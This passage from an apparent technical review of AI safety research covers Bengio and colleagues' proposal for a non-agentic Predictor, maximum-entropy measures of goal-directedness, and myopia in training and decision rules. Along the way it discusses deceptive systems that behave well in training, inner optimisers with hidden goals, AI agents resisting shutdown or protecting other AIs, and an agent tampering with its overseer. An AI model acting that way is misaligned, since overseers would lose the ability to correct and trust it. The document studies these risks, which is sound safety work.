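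These figures depend mainly on the independence assumption. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not need it and that the number is only illustrative. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. If one predictor in a thousand tended to underestimate psychological harm in general, it could make most of the 10,000 errors together, and R_shell might be closer to one in a thousand. An appendix to the July paper concedes that the sparsity could collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary with little increase in loss.

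Low-loss bands are also hard to sample because a random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one's. Drawing random networks therefore cannot show what share of networks at that loss would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands and using sampling methods from statistical physics. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

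They also offer a fallback that does not depend on C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior Pₙ, so it will eventually be safe if Pₙ is safe behind the same guardrail. The safety of Pₙ is a separate assumption, because many releases that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large risk. Neither result covers deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors.

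### Why ordinary pretraining is not enough

A single pretraining run on fixed text appears to meet Requirement 3.36, since the model's outputs don't change the text. Choosing checkpoints by their loss on other fixed text is also allowed.

Post-training on human ratings is different because it rewards answers for their effect on raters. Under the control-incentive test, there is no incentive to influence raters once the reward model is frozen. Requirement 3.36 is stricter because it forbids rewarding predicted consequences as well as real ones. A frozen reward model still violates it, since it rewards answers based on a prediction of whether people would approve.

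Although pretraining appears to ignore the consequences of predictions, Bengio and colleagues do not plan to start their Predictor from a pretrained language model. They write that pretraining on human text "plausibly leads to imitating human drives", such as self-preservation. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest, but do not test, that such imitation could explain some misbehaviour by current AI agents, especially actions that don't serve the user's goal, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI system.

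In March, however, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that a language model trained on human text "is not goal-directed as a predictive model". They added that a program that samples from such a model will often behave like an agent, since it imitates humans, who are agents, so the two statements are compatible.

Suppose that in nine out of ten training stories about a robot facing shutdown, the robot begs for its life. A well-calibrated model gives that continuation a probability of 0.9, and would have given it 0.1 if the robot had begged in only one story out of ten. The model has no preference about shutdown, but a program that samples its text from the model will write the plea about nine times out of ten. If the program can also use tools, it may act to prevent the shutdown.

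Consequence-invariance prevents training from rewarding goals that concern the world. It does not address goals that people have already written into the text, so Bengio and colleagues add a separate requirement on the data.

### Attributing claims to their sources

*Epistemic contextualisation* turns every training record into either a factual observation or a communication act. A *factual observation* reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A *communication act* reports that a particular source said something, with details such as the date and place of publication. By default, a record is a communication act. For example, "The product is safe" becomes "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true even if the product is dangerous.

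Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of posts claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on attributed records would learn more about the people who post it but would not necessarily become more likely to treat it as true.

Attribution alone would only teach a model who says what. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to consider the truth of each claim as a possible explanation of why someone made it. For example, given a record that a chemist reported a compound to be toxic, the Predictor must assign a probability that the compound is toxic. Bengio and colleagues assume that this will help the model learn facts, since one fact can explain many records from different sources. The July paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

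The trained Predictor can answer two kinds of question. It should estimate whether a claim is true when a user asks a factual question, such as whether a compound is toxic, and predict a chemist's words, much as a language model does, when a user asks what a chemist would write. After Bengio's talk, an audience member asked whether a system that predicts agents well must itself be capable of agency. Bengio answered that users can avoid this by asking only factual questions, and that anyone who asks what an agent would do has to face problems such as instrumental goals.

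The proposal doesn't remove the ability to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could recover ordinary next-word predictions from the Predictor, and they count this as evidence that it loses no capability. The safety benefit depends on which questions people ask. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse those about how agents would behave. This seems sensible, but it makes the question filter an important part of the safety case, and someone with direct access to the model could bypass the filter.

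### Objections and replies

Even if training never rewards steering, the network might develop an inner optimiser, a part that searches for options that score high on its own objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound does not depend on where a dangerous pattern comes from. To cause serious harm, an inner optimiser would have to produce many coordinated errors in the guardrail's estimates, and predictors with such errors should be rare at any given loss. They add that the Predictor can justify its answers with chains of explicit statements, which should make hidden goals easier to find.

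The reply's argument from counting errors is its weakest part, because a single inner optimiser could produce thousands of coordinated errors. How rare inner optimisers are depends on how easily a network comes to contain one. Prediction is a simple objective, as Hubinger and colleagues emphasise, and this is a more direct reason for optimism. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may contain beliefs that it cannot express in words, and that their proposal only partly solves the problem of making a model's reports match its internal knowledge.

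Another objection is that when forecasts change their own outcomes, training seems to have to accept either the static forecaster's error or the steering forecaster's influence. Bengio and colleagues handle this by training the Predictor to answer hypothetical questions such as "if the published forecast were q, how likely would a run be?" For the bank, the correct answer is 0.1 + 0.8q, whatever the actual forecast. Separate code, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a forecast that would come true if published, which here is 0.5. The Predictor gains nothing from the choice. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions as an open problem.

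The scaffold still has to choose when several forecasts would each come true if issued. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all would. The March paper suggests a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future, which would presumably be 0.6. The July paper also allows the scaffold to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the harmful event is a bank run, that is 0.1, and the system as a whole then has a preference about the bank. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the preference is in auditable code rather than in the network's weights. Meeting the criterion is therefore evidence about the Predictor alone.

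Outside criticism appears to address the wider plan that Bengio published in 2025, not the 2026 theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a system which only answers questions can still be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but it can do so only if the Predictor correctly estimates their risk and the developers have specified the right harm.

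The post also argues that a model cannot learn causes without acting, because several causal explanations can fit the same correlation. A commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes usually come before their effects. A fixed dataset can also contain the results of experiments, so the Predictor can learn from interventions that it did not choose. If an open question needed a new experiment, the Predictor would still have to wait for someone else to run it. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold run searches and other tools on the Predictor's behalf, but training the Predictor on the effects of its own actions would break the requirement.

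## Measuring how goal-directed the outputs are

To check a model against Requirement 3.36, you need to know how its developers trained it. An outsider can only observe the model's outputs and what happens next. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues proposed as a graded alternative to the yes-or-no intervention test, uses that evidence. MEG doesn't need a training score, so it can be applied to a network with frozen weights, which the control-incentive test can't evaluate.

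### From the intentional stance to a formula

MEG starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett calls this way of explaining a system the *intentional stance*. To measure how much a goal helps, we need to know what behaviour it predicts, both for agents that pursue it perfectly and for those that pursue it badly.

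For this, MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions that fit what you have assumed, the principle is to choose the most random, because any other choice would add an assumption. Here the assumption is an average utility. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these model policies all have the form

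m_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β · U(d′, s)),

where s is what the system observes, U(d, s) is the expected utility of choosing d after observing s, and β sets how strongly the policy favours options with high utility. If β is 0, the policy chooses uniformly at random. A large positive β makes it choose the best option almost every time, and a large negative β the worst.

The MEG of a policy π for a utility U is

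MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options in each, the average is over the choices π makes, and the maximum is over the model policies. MEG is how much better the best-fitting model policy predicts the system's choices than a uniform guess does. It is measured in nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural.

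For example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting model policy also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reached the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

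### Properties of the score

Multiplying the utility by any nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged because MEG is computed by searching over every β. If β were fixed at 1, the model policy would predict each move of the perfect mouse with probability 0.88, and doubling the utility would raise this to 0.98 although nothing about the mouse had changed.

MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always one of the model policies. It is never more than the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, because the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. A system that chooses uniformly scores 0, and one that follows a uniquely best policy scores the maximum. The maximum grows with the size of the problem, so a score means little unless we know the maximum. For example, a model that chooses 100 tokens from a vocabulary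 of 50,000 could score up to 1,082 nats.

A system also scores 0 for any utility that it cannot affect, because every policy then has the same average utility. The most random policy with that average is the uniform one, so it is the only model policy, and it predicts the system's decisions no better than chance.

For a known utility, MEG converts a system's average utility into a distance from chance, so two systems with the same average get the same score however differently they choose. This follows from a formula that MacDermott and colleagues use to compute MEG. As β increases, the accuracy of the prediction changes at a rate equal to the system's average utility minus the model policy's, and at β = 0 the prediction is exactly as accurate as a uniform guess. The entire curve, including its peak, therefore depends on the system only through its average utility.

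The score rises with distance from chance in either direction. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that systems that do worse than chance could be given negative scores, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

### Scores for the bank run

Suppose the forecaster may choose only 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, and the utility is 1 if a run occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If nobody publishes the forecast, it cannot affect whether a run occurs, so every forecaster scores 0.

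If a newspaper prints the forecast, the four options produce run rates of 0.1, 0.34, 0.5 and 0.9. A random choice among them gives an average of 0.46. A forecaster that always outputs 0.3 keeps the run rate below that average, so its best-fitting β is negative, about −1.6. The resulting model policy gives 0.3 a probability of 0.274, against 0.25 for a uniform guess, so the MEG is ln(0.274/0.25), or about 0.09 nats. For a forecaster that always outputs 0.5, the probability is 0.252 and the MEG is about 0.01 nats. A forecaster that always outputs 1 maximises the run rate, and the model policies can predict that output with certainty, so its MEG is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

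The last column of the table uses accuracy as the utility instead, measured as minus the squared error.

| Forecasts | Unpublished, utility is a run | Published, utility is a run | Published, utility is accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.38, worse than chance |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.39, worse than chance |
| Always 0, or always 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 1 equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

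The score in the third column can miss steering. It is close to zero for the static and retrained forecasters, and as high as possible for a steering forecaster that settles on 0 or 1. But the steering forecaster has no reason to prefer either forecast. If it alternated between them, runs would occur half the time on average, and it would score the same as the honest forecaster that always forecasts 0.5. It would still be steering the bank every day, but a utility that depends only on whether a run occurs cannot represent a tendency to make the outcome predictable.

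Accuracy can represent it. The steering forecaster scores 0.69 in the last column rather than 1.39 because two forecasts tie for best. However, the honest forecast of 0.5 scores 1.39, because it has the largest expected penalty of the four and MEG is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. Signed MEG gives the honest forecast −1.39, which correctly separates the two forecasters.

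The score also depends on which options are on the list. If the newspaper refused to print a forecast of 1, then 0.5 would be the forecast that raised the run rate most, and always saying 0.5 would score ln 3, or 1.10, instead of 0.01. The strength of the influence makes no difference. If a forecast of 1 produced a run rate only a hundredth of a percentage point higher than a forecast of 0 did, with the other two forecasts in proportion, the four expected utilities would be a rescaled version of the current ones, and every score in the third column would be the same. MEG measures how well a goal predicts the forecaster's choices, not how much the forecaster moves the bank, which the graphical tests also left open. A forecaster stuck on 1 for no reason therefore scores the same as one that always says 1 because it wants a run.

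When the forecast is unpublished and the utility is accuracy, always forecasting 0.3 scores the maximum of 1.39. This is consistent with the zeros in the table, because even an unpublished forecast affects its own accuracy. A plain predictor can therefore be as goal-directed as possible towards accuracy and not at all towards the bank, which is what porby's description condition requires.

### When nobody knows the goal

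In practice we rarely know which utility to test, so MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to a class of possible utilities and take the highest score that any of them achieves. The class can contain every utility function over some chosen *target variables*. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utilities to try: one that is higher if it does, one that is higher if it doesn't, and one that is the same either way. The first two have the same score because MEG doesn't depend on a utility's sign.

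Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can define one that rewards a system for doing whatever it does. Leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables avoids this problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative.

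A theorem in the same paper relates a system's scores for different targets. If a set of variables blocks every path from the system's decisions to a later target, the system scores at least as highly for those variables as for the later target. For example, a system that is goal-directed towards next week's events must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's, if tomorrow's events are the only route to next week's. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a goal without tracing consequences indefinitely. For a language model, though, the prompt and the output text block every path to the rest of the world. No target beyond the text can score higher than these two together, and a high score for them is not evidence of preferences about anything beyond the text.

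Whether the prompt is a target variable matters as much. MacDermott and colleagues advise including the instruction among the target variables when a system takes its goal from one. Suppose half of a model's prompts set up chess and half set up antichess, and each game is reduced to one move that either wins a piece or gives one away. The model wins a piece in chess and gives one away in antichess. If the target is the board alone, no utility predicts these moves better than chance, so the MEG is 0. Adding the prompt to the target raises the MEG to 0.69.

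This comes close to measuring what porby means by an unconditional preference, because it is the score that remains when the utility cannot depend on the prompt. But the score varies with the mix of prompts. If nine prompts in ten were for ordinary chess, the same model with the same policy would score 0.37 for the board alone. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, might fix this.

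### Experiments on a cliff edge

MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for simulated agents in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent one extra square up with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for any other square. To search for an unknown utility, the researchers trained a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square.

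In one experiment, an optimal policy was made progressively more random. With a 10 per cent chance of a random move, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that the network found. With a 50 per cent chance, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 is low for a mostly optimal policy, probably because the measure depends on average utility. Each fall loses so much utility that a few bring the average down to what a much more random policy could get.

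In the other experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true reward generally scores lower when the goal is easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The exception is a small rise from three squares to four. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts it well. In the first row, the search found a utility that fits worse than the true reward. The search guarantees only a lower bound, so a low score can mean that it missed a better fit.

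The experiments show that researchers can compute MEG when they can run any policy in the environment and observe the results. MacDermott and colleagues say that observational data alone would not be enough and the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Both limitations are serious for a language model because its environment includes its readers.

### Is it an agent or a device?

MEG compares a goal with random choice. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a simple mechanical rule. They describe a system either as an agent, which pursues some utility with a fixed rate of mistakes, or as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs. An observer begins by considering the two kinds of description equally likely. If M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and M_d is the same for devices,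 Bayes' rule gives

probability of an agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device's move could depend only on the square in front of it and its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and roughly 10^14 deterministic rules. The table shows how surprising the behaviour was under each kind of description, measured as the negative log probability in nats. A lower number means a better explanation.

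| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Changing balloons partway | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with probability 0.92 |

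The score for changing balloons allows for the agent occasionally switching goals. Without that allowance, the agent description scored 92.1, and the device description would have been the better explanation. The 66-step route shows that a system can be inefficient and still be much easier to explain as pursuing a goal.

We can apply the same formulas to the bank. Suppose a forecaster publishes 1 ten times, and the observer considers two goals, causing a run and preventing one. For devices, we use Orseau and colleagues' mixture, which initially treats the four forecasts as equally likely and updates after each one. The probability that the forecaster is an agent is then 0.93. If the forecaster had published 0.3 ten times, that probability would be less than one in two thousand, since neither goal explains that choice.

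But the figure of 0.93 depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. If they are only devices that always give the same forecast, with the four possible forecasts equally likely, the probability of an agent falls to 0.15. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. They also discuss an observer who considers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of those devices are programs that plan towards a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the program's length, and the distinction becomes much weaker. Penalising devices that need a lot of computing time reduces this problem.

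One of their examples, AlphaGo's policy network, suggests how a base model would fare. The network is part of a program that plays Go, and it reacts to each position without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically requires a long list of weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go is short to state. The intentional stance therefore suits it very well, even though its weights are frozen and it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test when considered alone. A base model's weights are just as hard to summarise, and "it predicts the next word" is a short description that fits its behaviour well. The intentional-stance test would probably classify a base model as an agent if that goal were on the observer's list, but the goal concerns the model's own output and not the world.

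### Looking for sparse goals

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) measures a policy's goal-directedness as a ratio of two probabilities, without choosing a particular goal. The numerator is the chance of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and then choosing a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the chance of getting it by drawing a policy at random. A policy that is optimal for many reward functions has a high ratio.

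Listing all the reward functions is rarely practical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each source. If it gives probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then by Bayes' rule the ratio is p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. They also use a version with *sparse* rewards, where only a few states or transitions carry any reward, so a policy has to look several steps ahead to do well.

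The classifier was tested on 10,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions each. The most useful feature for telling whether a policy came from a reward function was how often it stayed in the same state. Goal-directed policies stayed less often and reached states with more onward routes. Combining features improved accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04.

To extend the method to language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned two versions of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. They computed the loss on every token for one version and on a single randomly chosen token per sequence for the other. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to tell the versions apart, then applied it to models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It ranked the models trained on one token as the most sparse, those trained on ten tokens next and those trained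 on every token last. Xu and Rivera call this preliminary evidence that such classifiers generalise.

However, it is weak evidence about goals. In a grid world, a reward in one distant square forces an agent to plan a route there, because its moves determine where it goes. In fine-tuning on fixed text, the model's outputs don't change later tokens, so a loss on one token gives the model less feedback but doesn't make it plan. The classifier may have learned to detect how much feedback a model received.

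### Separating willingness from ability

A system may fail to reach a goal because it is not directed at it or because it lacks the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. They estimate a model's capabilities in controlled settings, work out the best behaviour those capabilities allow on a larger task, and then compare it with how the model behaves on that task.

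For example, suppose a model reads a bank's reserves correctly 90 per cent of the time when that is its only task. It should then get two such readings right about 81 per cent of the time. If a task needs both readings and the model succeeds in only 60 per cent of attempts because it often skips the second, its ability doesn't explain the shortfall.

The evaluation has four main tasks and covers models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they did not fully use their capabilities. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its task performance. The evaluation framework is open source.

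*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a separate approach, judging a system's choices by what it appears to believe. The study tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, could move through grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. Each prompt contained a map of the entire grid. The model's moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest.

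The researchers then added objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent without a key. The researchers suggest that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this. If so, this is a small example of a preference that did not come from the prompt.

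To estimate how GPT-OSS-20B represented the grid, the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. It identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, although a simpler linear classifier did much worse. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

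The reconstructed grid shows that the model contains information about the real grid, but not that it uses this information in the way the reconstruction implies. At every grid size, the model's moves agreed with the best route on the real grid at least as often as with the best route on the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the activations directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered all layers at once.

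None of these studies measured a base model without further training after pretraining. MacDermott and colleagues and Orseau and colleagues used simulated agents in grids, while the 2025 and 2026 evaluations used models that follow instructions. Xu and Rivera's fine-tuned Llama is the closest, because its extra training also consisted of predicting tokens in existing text, but they measured traces of that training, not whether the model pursued any goal in the world.

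Capability-based evaluation is difficult to extend to base models because it presupposes that the system has accepted a task. A base model given a task's instructions might continue them with more instructions. MEG could, in principle, be easier to apply. During pretraining, the score is 0 for every variable outside the model's output, since the text is fixed. In use, the outputs reach readers, so the score could be above 0, just as the static forecaster's score rises from 0 to 0.09 when the newspaper prints its forecast. To calculate it, someone would have to choose the target variables and find out how readers would have reacted to other outputs.

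### Whether the score belongs to the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such choices make objective measurement impossible. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the formal model somebody has chosen for it, rather than a property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are intended to break MEG. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every route is as good as wandering at random. The mouse's MEG is then 0, but they point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

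A defender can answer that both cases give the right result. A score of 0 means that the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, which is true. The proof that a system scores 0 for a utility it cannot affect relies on every policy having the same average utility, so it covers the black hole as well as the missing cheese. The score doesn't show that the mouse is indifferent to cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

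The argument about granularity is harder to dismiss. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or simply food. Similarly, a forecaster that raises the rate of bank runs might favour a run on this bank, a run on any bank or falling share prices. If these goals lead to the same choices in every situation tested, no behavioural score can distinguish them. Changing the situation, for example by adding a second bank, can separate some goals, but there will always be others left to separate. This may not matter much for safety, since an overseer who finds that a forecaster drives banks towards failure has reason to intervene before knowing exactly why.

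Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG uses diagrams of a single agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. They describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese, each of which must guess what the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. At the bank, the calculation was easy because depositors reacted to a forecast by a fixed rule. If depositors tried to work out the forecaster's motives and the forecaster anticipated this, the rule would change with the policy, and the scores in the table would no longer be valid. A defender of MEG can treat the other agents' current behaviour as part of the environment, but only while that behaviour stays the same.

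Reading goals from inside a network is open to the same criticism, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is limited because the classifiers read raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera read the activations of copies of one model. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the design of their classifiers might explain the failure.

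They also consider the reply that goal-directedness is a useful heuristic even if nobody can define it precisely, and say they are open to it as long as researchers state their assumptions. This seems the best defence. A train's speed depends on what you measure it against, but people who agree on the reference point will get the same answer. Similarly, people who agree on the options, the target variables and the class of utilities will calculate the same MEG for a forecaster.

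The defence works better for a claim about one target than for a claim about all of them. A score can support "This forecaster's choices are predictable from a preference for bank runs". But "This model has no preferences about the world" covers every possible target, and a researcher can test only some of them. Even after a hundred targets scored low, the next could score high. A single high score would count against the claim of no preferences, unless something simpler than a preference explained it.

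Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what goals the systems have. For a forecaster, this might mean a simulated town with several banks and newspapers, where researchers could watch whether banks fail more often when the forecaster publishes. They admit that a simulation that is realistic now may not resemble later use, because people keep changing how they use language models.

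## Checking for myopia in the objective, the decision rule and the computation

Nobody can test a model against every possible target in the world. A shortcut would be to show that the model disregards everything that happens after its next output, since it would then have no reason to steer depositors or gather resources. AI safety researchers call this *myopia*, and much of their interest in it comes from a worry about deception. A system that behaves well in training so that it can do something else later gives up a benefit now for a larger one later, which a myopic system would not do.

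People have used the word for three different properties, and a system can have one without the others:

- A training *objective* is myopic if it rewards each output without regard to what comes later. To test for this, inspect the training program and find which later scores each part of the model's work can affect.
- A *decision rule* is myopic if it picks the option with the best immediate result. To test for this, offer the system a small gain now that brings a larger loss later.
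- A *computation* is myopic if the work a network does for one output helps only with that output. To test for this, train a second network that gets no credit for preparing ahead, and compare the two.

### What the loss on a whole document rewards

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks that do a fixed amount of computation for each token. While working on one position, a transformer can also read intermediate results from earlier positions through attention. In pretraining, the loss on a document is the sum of the losses at all its positions. If the model predicts badly at position nine, training adjusts the computation there and the earlier computations that fed into it. So although each loss term concerns a single token, training reinforces computation at position five that helps prediction at position nine.

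This might seem to give the model a reason to make later text easier to predict. It doesn't, because the text is already there. Suppose 60 per cent of the documents in a corpus begin with "Dear", followed by one of eight equally common names, and the rest begin with "Once", always followed by "upon". A model that knows this and gives "Dear" probability p has an expected loss on the first two words of

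−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p) + 0.6 ln 8.

The last term, about 1.25, is the loss from predicting the name. The model can't reduce it by giving "Dear" a lower probability, because 60 per cent of the documents begin that way whatever it predicts. The best p is therefore 0.6, the same as if only the first word counted. A model scored on text it wrote itself could avoid all loss by always writing "Once upon".

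Caspar Oesterheld has suggested a toy model that separates the two effects. A network receives an input x and has to predict z₁ and then z₂. It has three parts:

- f turns x into a summary
- g₁ predicts z₁ from the summary
- g₂ predicts z₂ from the summary and the true z₁

Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the loss on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce the loss on z₂.

For example, let x be two coin flips, a and b, and suppose the summary has room for only one of them. z₁ matches a 90 per cent of the time, and z₂ always matches b. If f passes on a, the expected loss is 0.33 on z₁ and 0.69 on z₂, for a total of 1.02. If f passes on b, the loss is 0.69 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. Training therefore favours passing on b, even though g₁ then does no better than chance. The network gives up accuracy on z₁ to gain accuracy on z₂, so f is not myopic. This trade-off comes from the limited space, and with room for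 both flips f would pass on both.

But nothing rewards the network for predicting a z₁ that would make z₂ easier, because g₂ sees the true z₁ and not the prediction. If the developers gave g₂ the prediction instead, training would adjust f toward sending g₁ whatever made g₁'s output most useful to g₂, unless the training program blocked that adjustment.

Reinforcement learning on whole answers replaces the true z₁ with the model's own words. For example, reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When developers reward the final answer, training reinforces each step based on the answer it leads to.

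| What the score covers | Example | Rewards early work for helping later outputs | Rewards outputs for changing what comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, with no adjustments to earlier positions | "Myopic training", described below | no | no |
| A document of fixed text | Pretraining | yes | no |
| A whole answer or task | Reinforcement learning on ratings | yes | yes, within the answer or task |
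| Results over many episodes | Population-based training | yes | yes, beyond the episode |

LawZero's consequence-invariance concerns only the last column, so a model can satisfy it while doing a lot of computation to help with later tokens.

### Agents that care only about now

A common way to make a decision rule myopic is to change how it discounts the future. An agent with discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so an agent with γ = 0 counts only the present step. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, proposes testing such agents with a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. Pressing is worthwhile when 1 − 10γ is positive, so when γ is below 0.1. Hubinger and the co-author want agents that reliably press, because an agent that holds back is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive system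 would.

An agent with γ = 0 may still refrain from pressing. Suppose it reasons that the agents in other episodes run the same program and so choose as it does. Pressing would then give it a total of 1 − 10 = −9, because the previous agent would also have pressed, while refraining would give it 0. It therefore refrains, although it cares only about its own episode and cannot affect the previous one. This reasoning, called superrationality, lets agents coordinate without causal contact.

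The same reasoning could turn an honest forecaster into a steering one. Suppose the bank's depositors react to yesterday's forecast, p, so that today's run rate is 0.1 + 0.8p, and that the forecaster cares only about today's penalty. If it takes p as given, it reports the true rate. Over the days its forecasts approach 0.5, like the retrained forecaster's, and its penalty approaches 0.25. But if it assumes that yesterday's copy published whatever it publishes today, a forecast of 0 or 1 appears to cut the penalty to 0.1. It then behaves like the steering forecaster, even though it doesn't care about tomorrow.

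Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance it is already past that step will refrain, because the expected penalty exceeds the one point it gains by pressing. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave well in training in case it is actually in use, where its behaviour matters. Hubinger and his co-author also consider an agent that defers to its earlier self because that self might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist.

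Even without such exotic reasoning, an agent with a myopic rule can pursue any goal, including "never press the button". The two authors observe that every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. Utility functions in general are too easy to satisfy for the same reason. A myopic agent may also have a strong preference about the present state of the world, because myopia limits only how far ahead a preference reaches. In their example, an agent that cares only about its overseer's approval now has an incentive to tamper with the overseer's brain.

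### A rule that ignores other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a rule designed to remove the reasons for deception. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best causal consequences. "Lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT) first edits the agent's causal graph by cutting the last arrow on every path from the agent's decision to another decision, including the agent's own later decisions. The agent then chooses as though nobody, including its future self, will react to what it does. Where a cut leaves the graph missing an input, the agent fills it with a fixed guess about its own action.

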